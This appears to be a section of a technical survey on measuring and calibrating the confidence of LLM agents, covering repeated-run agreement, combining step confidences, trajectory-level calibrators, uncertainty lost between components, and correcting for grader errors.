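GraphACM lowers the score when runs disagree, whether or not the difference matters. Looking around first and walking straight to the countertop were both fine ways to begin, but the score treats that split the same as one between buying the right ticket and buying the wrong one. The graph does show where the runs diverged and whether they converged again, so a reviewer can check that decision without reading ten transcripts.

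The evaluator's description of a state determines whether separate runs can meet again in the graph. For AppWorld, Ma and colleagues describe a state by the sequence of successful calls that changed something. Two runs that made the same two bookings in opposite orders would therefore never meet again, even though the order no longer matters. A looser description would merge them, but it might also merge states that require different next actions.

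Consistent failure is the more dangerous case. On τ²-bench, Bouchard and Chauhan's judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs and in 40% of pairs of failed ones. Agreement is informative because failures vary more, but two failed runs still match quite often. When an agent fails most of the time, agreement can even predict failure instead of success. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34 on them, though that figure is very uncertain because it rests on just 12 successes.

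Repeated runs can also agree because of faulty data. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) fed a small model false but well-formed customer records and found that some of these records pushed the model towards actions that change the database. Ten runs that read the same false record could easily make the same wrong change.

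Training an agent to be consistent carries the same risk. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen models by rewarding low RSD, without rewarding correctness. Afterwards, results usually varied less between runs, and average progress on the tasks rose. But on one τ²-bench task, the agent failed more consistently: average progress over eight runs fell from 0.375 to 0.125, while its standard deviation fell from 0.52 to 0.35. The 7-billion-parameter model's RSD fell from 0.67 to 0.32 on ToolSandbox, a general set of tool-use tasks, but did not improve on τ²-bench. The study used only eight test tasks from each benchmark.

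### The cost of running everything again

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Ma and colleagues spent roughly $245 on GPT-5.4-mini for 502 tasks, or about 50 cents a task, which is affordable for short tasks in a simulator. Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling infeasible for long tasks.

It is also doubtful how much the extra runs buy. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of tasks, with three extra runs per task. For each family of methods, they took the best variant for each model and set of tasks and averaged the AUROCs:

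| Method | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Judging whether outcomes match | 3 | 3 | 0.686 |
| Asking the model about its finished run | 0 | 1 | 0.691 |

The first row had four variants to choose from, the second had one and the third had two, so the first row's small lead may come from having more chances to do well. Asking one question about the finished run was therefore about as informative on average as doing three more runs. One exception was Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, where judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.87 and the better form of self-assessment had 0.43. More runs might also improve judged agreement, since its average on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three.

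In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that taking a majority vote across repeated runs improved results by at most two percentage points for agents that reason in several steps. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding which results to trust, and it did better than stated confidence on a shared set of 100 questions. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend comparing runs mainly where someone is already paying for several attempts, or where an error would be serious enough to justify them.

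Some actions can't be repeated just to test an agent. An evaluator who runs the booking agent ten times on the real airline's website will buy ten tickets. The first purchase may also take the last cheap seat, so the second run would face a different task. A copy of the environment solves both problems, but outside benchmarks few evaluators have a copy of an airline's booking system, and none can duplicate the traveller. Simulated customers also add noise. Bouchard and Chauhan's simulated customer gave new replies in every run, so some of the disagreement they measured came from the conversation and not from the agent alone.

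A safer method is to stop before any action that changes something, sample several proposals for that action and compare them without executing any. So far this has worked less well. When Bouchard and Chauhan held the transcript fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. In Ye and colleagues' tests, comparing ten sampled calls gave an AUROC of 0.74, while the probability of the most likely call, which takes no extra sampling, gave 0.76.

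When a model is asked several times for its next action, its proposals are often too similar to show whether the action is right. Ye and colleagues found that their models gave tokens in function calls an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions. Xu and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's choice among 17 possible actions in a shop's customer service. The median was about 0.005 nats, compared with 2.83 if all the actions were equally likely. At that level, the model would propose the same action almost every time, whether or not it was right. Comparing complete runs can reveal more, because small differences can lead to different outcomes, but by then a purchase or deletion has already happened unless the runs take place in a copy of the environment.

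## Getting from confidence in steps to confidence in the whole run

Repeating a run takes a lot of compute, and some runs can't be repeated. Asking an agent for a step confidence, the probability that its current action is right, takes only a few extra tokens per step. The simplest way to turn these numbers into a probability for the whole run is to multiply them. If an agent is 95% confident in each of 20 steps, this would give 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake.

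Multiplying the step confidences is valid only if the 95% is accurate and the steps succeed or fail independently. Even then, the product is the chance of a run without mistakes, which may differ from the chance that the task gets done.

### Calibrated steps with a wrong product

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show that calibrated step confidences are not enough to work out how likely the whole run is to succeed. An agent takes two steps and states 50% confidence in each. Suppose both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so the confidences are perfectly calibrated. Their product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step needs heads and the second needs tails. The confidences are still calibrated and their product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds.

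The missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. If the steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and are uncorrelated, the chance that both succeed is 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. Whatever the correlation, it stays between 0.8 and 0.9. An agent's steps are probably positively correlated, because a mistake early in a run tends to cause others. If so, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds.

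An exact product does exist, but it uses different probabilities. Let $q_t$ be the chance that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds 90% of the time overall but 95% of the time after a successful first step, so the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Such small differences compound over many steps. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time overall, but each step after the first succeeds 98% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all 20 succeed is then 0.95 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 if the steps were independent.

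The conditional rates are harder to measure because only runs that are still clean when they reach a step can be used to estimate the rate for that step. If $q_t$ is 0.95 at every step, about 38 of 100 runs are still clean when they reach step 20.

The calculations so far multiplied average success rates. Multiplying the confidences an agent states in a particular run can be more accurate, because those vary from run to run. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the agent states 100% for each of two steps and is always right. On hard tasks it states 50% for each, and the steps succeed independently half the time. Its average step success rate is 75%, which gives a product of 56%. But the products of its stated confidences are 100% on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, which match the actual success rates. This works because the steps are correlated only through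 the task's difficulty, which the agent's confidences already take into account. As the coin example shows, calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee that the product will be right.

### What counts as a successful step

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a step succeeded. Suppose the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket to Stansted for the traveller with a meeting near Heathrow. The payment goes through, so the step achieves its local goal, but it ruins the task.

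Evaluators can therefore label a step by whether it achieved its local goal, or by whether success is still possible after it. They can usually check the local goal straight away, from an error message or a confirmation, but a run can fail even though every step achieved its local goal. The second label matches the outcome of the run more closely. Once success becomes impossible it stays impossible, so a run succeeds exactly when success is still possible after every step, including the last. However, nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, and working out whether a successful continuation exists is much the same problem as forecasting the outcome.

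Lin and colleagues' claim that this rule removes the mismatch between calibrated steps and the product seems too strong. The rule handles the coin example in which the steps need opposite results, since success is never possible there and the right confidence in the first step is zero. But when both steps need heads, success remains possible after each step half the time, so stating 50% twice is still calibrated and the product is still one quarter instead of one half. The rule makes the outcomes multiply correctly, but for the confidences to do the same, they must also be conditional on the earlier steps.

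### When agents repair their mistakes

Agents often recover from a failed step, for example by retrying a search or correcting a wrong date, so neither product gives the probability that the run succeeds. With local labels, even the exact chain gives only the probability that no step fails.

One way to allow for repairs is to describe a run as moving between a few states. Lin and colleagues review a method of this type by Tran-Truong and Le, which treats the agent as a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent is either on track or in trouble. From "on track", it finishes the task at the next step with probability 0.10, stays on track with probability 0.85 and gets into trouble with probability 0.05. From "in trouble", it gets back on track with probability 0.5, stays in trouble with probability 0.4 and fails for good with probability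 0.1. If $r$ is the chance of eventual success from each state, then

$$r_{\text{on track}} = 0.10 + 0.85\,r_{\text{on track}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{trouble}}, \qquad r_{\text{trouble}} = 0.5\,r_{\text{on track}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{trouble}}$$

The solution gives a 92% chance of success from "on track" and 77% from "in trouble". If trouble always led to failure, the first figure would fall to 67%. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that only the current state matters. An agent that gets back on track after wasting thirty steps is less likely to succeed than one that never went off track, at least when the number of steps is limited.

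### Wrong steps in household tasks

Lin and colleagues measured how steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 134 games about four times each, for a total of 512 runs, with a limit of 50 steps per run. At every step it stated its confidence in the current action and a success forecast for the task. (The forecast became overconfident late in the runs.)

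ALFWorld suits this experiment because it includes a hand-coded planner that can find a route to the goal from the current state. The main labelling rule counted a step as right if it did not make the remaining plan longer. This label is local, but it is better than most local labels because it depends on the final goal.

The product of average step success rates was too low, as expected. At 20 steps it was 0.490, while the share of runs with no wrong step was 0.622. At 50 steps the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. These shares must cover only the runs that lasted that long, because 311 of all 512 runs (0.607) had no wrong step at all. Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap between the two figures. At 20 steps the limit was 0.233 and the actual gap was 0.132. At 50 steps the limit was 0.757, which rules out very little.

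The strength of the dependence between steps varied with the labelling rule. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right, comparing only runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not affect the result. The correlation was 0.035 under the main rule, 0.178 when any action the environment allowed counted as right, and 0.395 when a step had to make progress. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations under the same three rules were 0.021, 0.267 and 0.265, though the 0.021 could be chance. The main rule accepted about 96% of steps, which left few failures for measuring the correlation. An evaluator who reported only the result under that rule would conclude that the steps were almost independent.

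The labels also show where each run first went wrong:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 512 | 416 |
| Tasks completed | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Runs with a wrong step | 201 | 258 |
| Average position of the first wrong step | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Remaining plan later returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
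| Task completed despite the wrong step | 10% | 8% |

Step confidence gave no warning of these errors. Qwen was generally underconfident about its steps. Over the first ten steps, its mean confidence was 22.5 percentage points below its success rate, so the mean was at most 0.775. Its stated confidence in its first wrong action was higher than that, at 0.856.

Most of the damage looked repairable, since in six runs out of ten the remaining plan later shrank back to its length before the error. Lin and colleagues conclude that the runs failed because undoing the damage used up the budget. That fits their finding that only 3% of Qwen's runs succeeded when the first error came early. But task difficulty must explain some of the failures. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and had a 97% success rate, while the hardest took 46 steps and had a 14% success rate. Hard tasks give an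 agent more chances to make a wrong step and would often end in failure anyway.

Avoiding wrong steps did not guarantee success either. The figures in the table imply that about 68 of Qwen's 311 runs without a wrong step did not complete the task. A step that leaves the distance to the goal unchanged counts as right, so an agent can wander until the limit without making a mistake. The 0.622 at 20 steps is therefore not a success rate for the task. Even if multiplying step probabilities worked perfectly, it would give the probability of a run without wrong steps, while a user cares about the probability that the task gets completed.

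### Overconfident steps in chains of questions

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the two sources of error, bad step confidences and dependence between steps. They joined unrelated questions into chains of four, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of question source and conversation format.

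The model answered 73% to 79% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 90% to 98%. Multiplying the confidences in each chain made the overconfidence much worse. The predicted success rate for chains was 65% to 91%, but only 29% to 42% succeeded. ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for chains.

In three of the four combinations, the correlation between errors was close to zero. For mathematics questions in a shared conversation it was slightly positive (0.089), but the 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.16 barely excludes zero, and with four combinations tested this could be chance. For these chains, the error in the prediction splits up as follows:

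| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average product of the stated confidences | 0.840 |
| Product of the actual success rates | 0.372 |
| Share of chains that succeeded | 0.420 |

Overconfidence raised the prediction by 0.840 − 0.372 = 0.468. Ignoring the dependence lowered it by 0.420 − 0.372 = 0.048, about a tenth as much. A small logistic regression on summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum, cut the ECE for these chains from 0.420 to 0.145 without modelling dependence.

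For short chains, then, correcting the step confidences comes first. The experiment can't show that dependence is unimportant for agents, because its questions were unrelated and no answer relied on an earlier one. On ALFWorld, where each action changes what the agent faces next, ignoring dependence added an error of 0.132 by step 20. The step confidences there were also too low, so both errors pushed the product down. Applying the question chains' correction for overconfidence to ALFWorld would make the estimates worse.

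### Means, minimums and weights

Many methods avoid the product and summarise the steps in some other way. The choice of summary can reverse which run looks safer, as three invented runs show:

| Run | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 9 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 40 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

The mean hides the one bad step in the second run. The minimum shows it but does not account for the number of steps. The product reflects both the bad step and the number of steps, but it shrinks with every step, so over a long run it becomes partly a measure of length. If the step probabilities are right and every step has to succeed, the minimum is an upper limit on the chance of success, as it was for the claims in a paragraph.

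The AUROCs that Oh and colleagues reported for τ²-bench, mentioned earlier, came from taking the mean over each run. Two of their measures used the agent's token probabilities (the average negative log-probability and the average entropy), and the third was its stated confidence. The AUROCs varied as follows:

| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
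| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these results are close to chance. The correlation with success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, and Kimi's telecom scores are based on very few failures. Weak results are not surprising, because an average over all the tokens in a run gives each token in a polite greeting as much weight as each token in the refund the agent issues two turns later.

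Other summaries are not reliably better. Bouchard and Chauhan computed the probability of each action an agent wrote and compared several ways of combining these probabilities over the turns. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23 and the mean over all actions had 0.73. With GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first action had 0.61 and the mean had 0.38. The mean did worse than chance in 9 of their 20 combinations of model and task. Many of these figures are uncertain by about 0.10 either way, but a rule chosen on one model can't be trusted on another without a new test.

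A natural improvement is to give important steps more weight. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in work from 2024 and 2025, multiplies each step's uncertainty by a weight that depends on the agent's situation, then adds up the results. Doubt about buying a ticket would then count for more than doubt about the wording of a search. According to Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026), the method uses hidden Markov models, which infer an unobserved state, such as whether a run is going off course, from a series of signals. The weights need training data that indicate the agent's situation, which few collections of runs include, so Bouchard and Chauhan could test only simplified versions.

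UProp (Duan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones. Suppose the booking agent isn't sure whether "next Friday" means the 12th or the 19th and picks the 12th. It may then be certain of every later action, since searching for flights on the 12th is clearly right given that date. Step-by-step measures would show one doubtful step followed by many confident ones. UProp samples several alternative paths and compares the agent's actions along each. If the later actions differ according to the date it picked, part of their uncertainty comes from that choice. Lin and colleagues explain that the method divides the total among the decisions using the chain rule for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

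Neither method directly produces a probability of success, so someone still has to fit a curve from the score to observed outcomes. UProp also requires more compute for the extra paths.

Mao proposes a cheaper rule that needs no training. Before each tool call, the method estimates from the model's token probabilities what kind of result the agent expects, such as success, an error or a timeout. The agent's running confidence is then

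$$c_t = \delta\, c^{\text{raw}}_t + (1-\delta)\, c_{t-1}\,\gamma$$

where $c^{\text{raw}}_t$ is the confidence in the current step alone, $\delta$ sets how much the current step counts, and $\gamma$ works out as the probability that the agent gave to the kind of result it actually got. Take $\delta$ = 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9 both in the current step and before it. If the tool returned a success that the agent had expected with 90% probability, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85. If the tool returned an error that the agent had thought only 5% likely, the new confidence is 0.39. Unlike the averages, this rule reacts to what comes back from outside the model. But it penalises only surprise, so a search that returns plausible fares for the wrong week would leave the confidence high. For agents it is so far a plan and not a tested method.

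### Estimating eventual success directly

Another approach is to estimate, at each step, the chance that the whole run will succeed, instead of combining judgments about single steps. Each estimate takes into account everything the agent has done so far, so it replaces the earlier ones. In the flight search described earlier, the chance of a successful booking was 60% at the start and rose to 90% when the search found a good fare. Multiplying the two would give 54%, which is not a useful probability.

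This matters for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers use them mainly to train other models or to choose between solutions. Oh and colleagues point out that combining these scores is the same problem as combining step confidences, and that Lightman and colleagues (2024) used both the product and the minimum. Whether it makes sense to multiply the scores depends on how the model was trained. If people marked each step as right or wrong, the score estimates the chance that the step is right, and the product approximates the chance that the whole solution has no errors. Other developers label each step using rollouts, continuing from that point several times and counting how often the continuation succeeds. A model trained on those labels estimates the chance of eventual success, so its scores shouldn't be multiplied. If it gave 0.8 at each of five steps, the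 estimated chance of success after the fifth would be 0.8, but the product would be 0.33.

Rollouts also account for repairs, because a continuation that makes a mistake and corrects it counts as a success. The estimate depends on which model continues the run, so if a stronger model finishes the task from each point, the scores will be too high for the agent in use. Like repeated runs, rollouts need an environment that can be copied or reset.

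*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* avoids continuations by labelling every step of a recorded run with that run's final outcome. This takes little compute, but the labels are noisy, since a good first step gets the label "failure" if the agent makes a mistake later that ruins the task. Over many runs the noise averages out, so a model trained on these labels still learns the chance of success from situations like the current one.

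An evaluator can also divide the task into parts after a run has finished, rather than dividing the run by time. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) starts with the claim that the agent completed its task and uses a language model to split it into simpler claims. For the booking, the claims might be that the ticket is for the right Friday, the airport is acceptable and the price is within the limit. The model attaches evidence from the run to each claim and marks whether the evidence supports it, undermines it or leaves it unverified. Another model call assigns each claim a probability, and the method multiplies these probabilities to get a confidence for the whole task.

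Since the claims concern the final result, a mistake that the agent later corrected does not make them false. But this method again multiplies probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent and that the list is complete. If the agent misread the request, several claims are likely to be false together, and multiplying them gives too low a figure. If the model forgot to list a requirement, the figure would be too high.

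### A calibrator trained on whole runs

With enough labelled runs, an evaluator doesn't have to choose a rule for combining steps and can fit one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It starts from the log-probabilities of all the tokens that the agent generated and summarises them in 48 features of four types:

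- how confidence changes from step to step, including sudden jumps
- how much it varies within a step
- its level in the first and last steps
- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic regression then turns the 48 features $x$ into one probability, $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to runs with known outcomes. A second version drops the features that contribute little. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, the regression had lower errors than neural networks that take the log-probabilities directly as input, and its results varied much less.

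They tested it on eight sets of tasks, mostly questions that the agent answered by writing and running code. A Gemini model judged the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC:

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.66 | 0.454, 0.59 | 0.656, 0.61 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.101, 0.70 | 0.424, 0.61 | 0.686, 0.60 |
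| The same, with a fitted temperature | 0.071, 0.70 | 0.139, 0.61 | 0.436, 0.63 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration (reduced) | 0.068, 0.75 | 0.102, 0.71 | 0.031, 0.64 |

The most striking result, the fall from 0.436 to 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam, is weaker evidence for the features than it seems. Temperature scaling, as people usually apply it to a single probability, can move that probability towards 50% or away from it but never across, so it can't correct the confidence of an agent that is confident and fails most of the time. The regression has a constant term, so it can simply learn that success is rare. Platt scaling of the last step's probabilities also has a constant term and would have made a fairer comparison. The AUROCs are better evidence for the features, because a change in the general level of confidence doesn't affect them. They improved by 0.05 on SimpleQA and 0.10 on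 GPQA, and by less than 0.02 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The regression weights also indicate which features the calibrator relies on. On GPQA, whose questions need long reasoning, most of the weight was on the first and last steps, especially the last. On SimpleQA, the weight was spread over several types of feature. No single type was enough.

That last result matters because run length can be a strong predictor. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* found that step position and output length predicted the run's outcome with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. In two of the three environments, this beat the confidence the researcher had trained the agent to state. Length is a legitimate clue once a run is over, but a method that scores well only because failed runs are long adds nothing for someone who can already see the number of steps.

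A calibrator trained on one kind of task sometimes works on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one on SimpleQA, and on HotpotQA it did slightly better than a calibrator trained on HotpotQA itself (an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082). On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. In the transfer from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, but the AUROC was about 0.64, the same as with direct training. The calibrator still ranked the runs equally well, and only its estimate of how often they succeed was wrong. A small number of labelled runs from the new task might be enough to correct that.

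They also trained a general calibrator on seven of the sets and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which has open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.65 against 0.69) were worse. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is barely worse, so the general calibrator's forecasts gave little information about which of these runs had succeeded.

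All the features require token probabilities. Evaluators who also have access to a model's weights could use its internal activations, which the model computes anyway as it writes each step. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares Holistic Trajectory Calibration on coding agents with methods that read these activations.

### Doubt that disappears between components

Many systems divide a task among several components, such as one model that plans, another that searches and a third that writes the answer. Each usually passes on only its result. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty can be lost along the way. Suppose the component that reads the traveller's request is 55% sure that "next Friday" means the 12th. It sends "12 June" to the component that books flights. The format has room only for a date, so the booking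 component can't tell that the date was uncertain. It finds a flight on the 12th, checks that the ticket matches its instructions and reports 98% confidence.

That 98% may be perfectly calibrated as the chance that the ticket matches the instructions. The chance that it matches the traveller's request is about 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.54. Multiplying is correct here because the 98% is conditional on the date being right, but no component has both numbers. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain guess is passed on as a definite instruction and later components rely on it more than they should.

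The second component can try to re-estimate the risk from what it receives. It might find that flights on the 12th are sold out, or that the traveller's hotel booking starts on the 19th. But if nothing conflicts with the date, it cannot detect that the first component was uncertain about it.

The simplest remedy is to send the 55% along with the date. Shi and colleagues think one number is too little, because it doesn't show what the doubt is about or what to do about it. A note in words ("the request may mean the 19th") would let the booking component ask the traveller, although models don't always describe their uncertainty accurately. Shi and colleagues prefer to pass on part of the first model's internal activations, which they call latent uncertainty. This requires access to both models' internals and a way to make them compatible, and a person supervising the system couldn't read the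 activations.

Their experiments give some support to the general idea. In every model they tested, adding an uncertainty signal to the output passed from one model to the next reduced the second model's overconfidence. This doesn't show that the second model became better at telling good inputs from bad ones, since any warning might lower its confidence in all of them. They also had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer HotpotQA questions several times, grouped its answers by meaning, and tested how well different signals revealed whether the answers had varied. The model's internal activations worked better than the answer alone, a single score or a description in words. This comparison favours activations because the target was the model's own variability, and Kossen and colleagues had already found that probes can read this from activations fairly well. A component that has to act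 on the answer also needs a signal of whether it is correct.

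## Establishing whether the answer or the run was correct

Every metric for confidence compares the confidence with a verdict on whether the output was right. The verdict comes from a grader, which can be a string match, a test suite, a model or a person, and all of these make mistakes. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat each verdict as the truth, so the grader's mistakes look like errors in confidence.

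Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 90 are right. The grader passes 81 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, so accuracy appears to be 83%. The model also gives 100 answers at 20% confidence, of which 20 are right. The grader passes 18 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so accuracy appears to be 34%. The grader's errors therefore make the model look overconfident at 90% confidence and underconfident at 20%.

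Over all 200 answers, ECE is 0.105 instead of zero, and AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The signed gap is only −0.035 because the two distortions mostly cancel, so it does little to reveal the problem with the grader.

### Correcting for the grader's error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can undo the distortion. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, $q_0$ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, and $\theta$ the true accuracy. The expected pass rate is $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

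$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.8, so the apparent 0.83 becomes 0.63/0.7 = 0.9 and the apparent 0.34 becomes 0.14/0.7 = 0.2. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that grade other models. People check a sample of the graded answers, and the evaluator estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from that sample.

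The correction also magnifies chance errors in the pass rate. Dividing by 0.7 makes them 1.4 times as large. With a grader that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of output, they become five times as large. Uncertainty about $q_0$ and $q_1$ adds further error, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both sources. For a grader with $q_0$ = 0.7 and $q_1$ = 0.9 that passes 30% of a very large test set, getting an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 human-checked answers. Choosing the right mix of correct and wrong answers to check can reduce that number.

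The checked sample may contain a different share of correct answers from the test set, because each error rate concerns only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. But the formula assumes that both rates are the same in every group of answers it is applied to, and a calibration measurement applies it to groups with different confidence. Suppose assured writing sways the grader. It still passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, but it passes 60% of the wrong answers given at 90% confidence and only 15% of those given at 20%. For the same calibrated model:

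| Confidence | True accuracy | Pass rate | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| All answers | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.55 |

The correction gives exactly the right overall accuracy but the wrong accuracy for both groups. At 90% confidence, the corrected accuracy is further from the true value than the raw accuracy.

Estimating the grader's error rates separately at each confidence level would fix this, but people would have to check many answers. If a model is calibrated at 90%, they would have to check about 1,000 answers given at that confidence to find 100 wrong ones. Differences in writing style cause the same problem when an evaluator compares models. If the grader misses more errors from the model that writes more persuasively, error rates measured on the other model will not correct for this.

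### When grader and confidence respond to length

A grader's mistakes can also change which confidence method looks best. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when this happens. Let $a$ be the share of passed answers that really are right and $b$ the share of failed answers that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, their result simplifies to

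$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

The factor $a+b-1$ depends only on the grader and the answers. It moves every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so as long as it is positive, the better method still has the higher AUROC on average. This ordering is no longer guaranteed if the grader's mistakes correlate with the confidence score. If the grader tends to pass wrong answers that a method is confident about, or to fail right ones that it doubts, that method's AUROC will be too high, and other methods won't get the same advantage.

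Answer length can cause such a correlation. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score usually combines the fraction of the answer's words that are in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words that are. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the fractions are 1/6 and 1, and the score is 0.29, so this correct answer fails if the pass mark is 0.5. The incorrect answer "Treaty of Paris" would pass against the reference "Treaty of Versailles", with a score of 0.67.

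So this grader tends to mark long answers wrong. The probability a model assigns to its whole answer, a common confidence score, is also lower for long answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are single words, half are sentences, and 60% of each kind are right. The grader marks every wrong answer wrong, along with half of the right sentences. A confidence score that is high for single words and low for sentences then has a measured AUROC of 0.65, although it contains no information about which answers are right.

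Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with eight confidence methods, seven graders, four sets of factual questions and four models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models answered each question in one short sentence. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the confidence methods, with the biggest shifts for answer probability, its length-adjusted version and classifiers trained on the models' activations. The strongest evidence came from a test that used answer length as the confidence score. Length was competitive with real methods when the grader compared words or embeddings, but ranked last when the grader was a language model.

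They also had four people judge each of 450 answers. A prompted language model (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the people. A version of ROUGE-L that measures only the share of the reference's words found in the answer came next. It doesn't penalize long answers, but a model can get full marks by listing several guesses, such as "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" for the capital of Australia. The results of the word-matching and embedding graders also depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best mark differed between sets of questions.

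This casts some doubt on older rankings of confidence methods. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L in the original work on semantic entropy, which Santilli and colleagues list among the methods that length might affect because it can use answer probabilities.

### Objections to model graders

Santilli and colleagues recommend using model graders where possible, after checking them against human judgments on the same task. Their own check was fairly narrow because all 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the grader. It therefore could not show whether the grader scores answers from its own model family more leniently than others.

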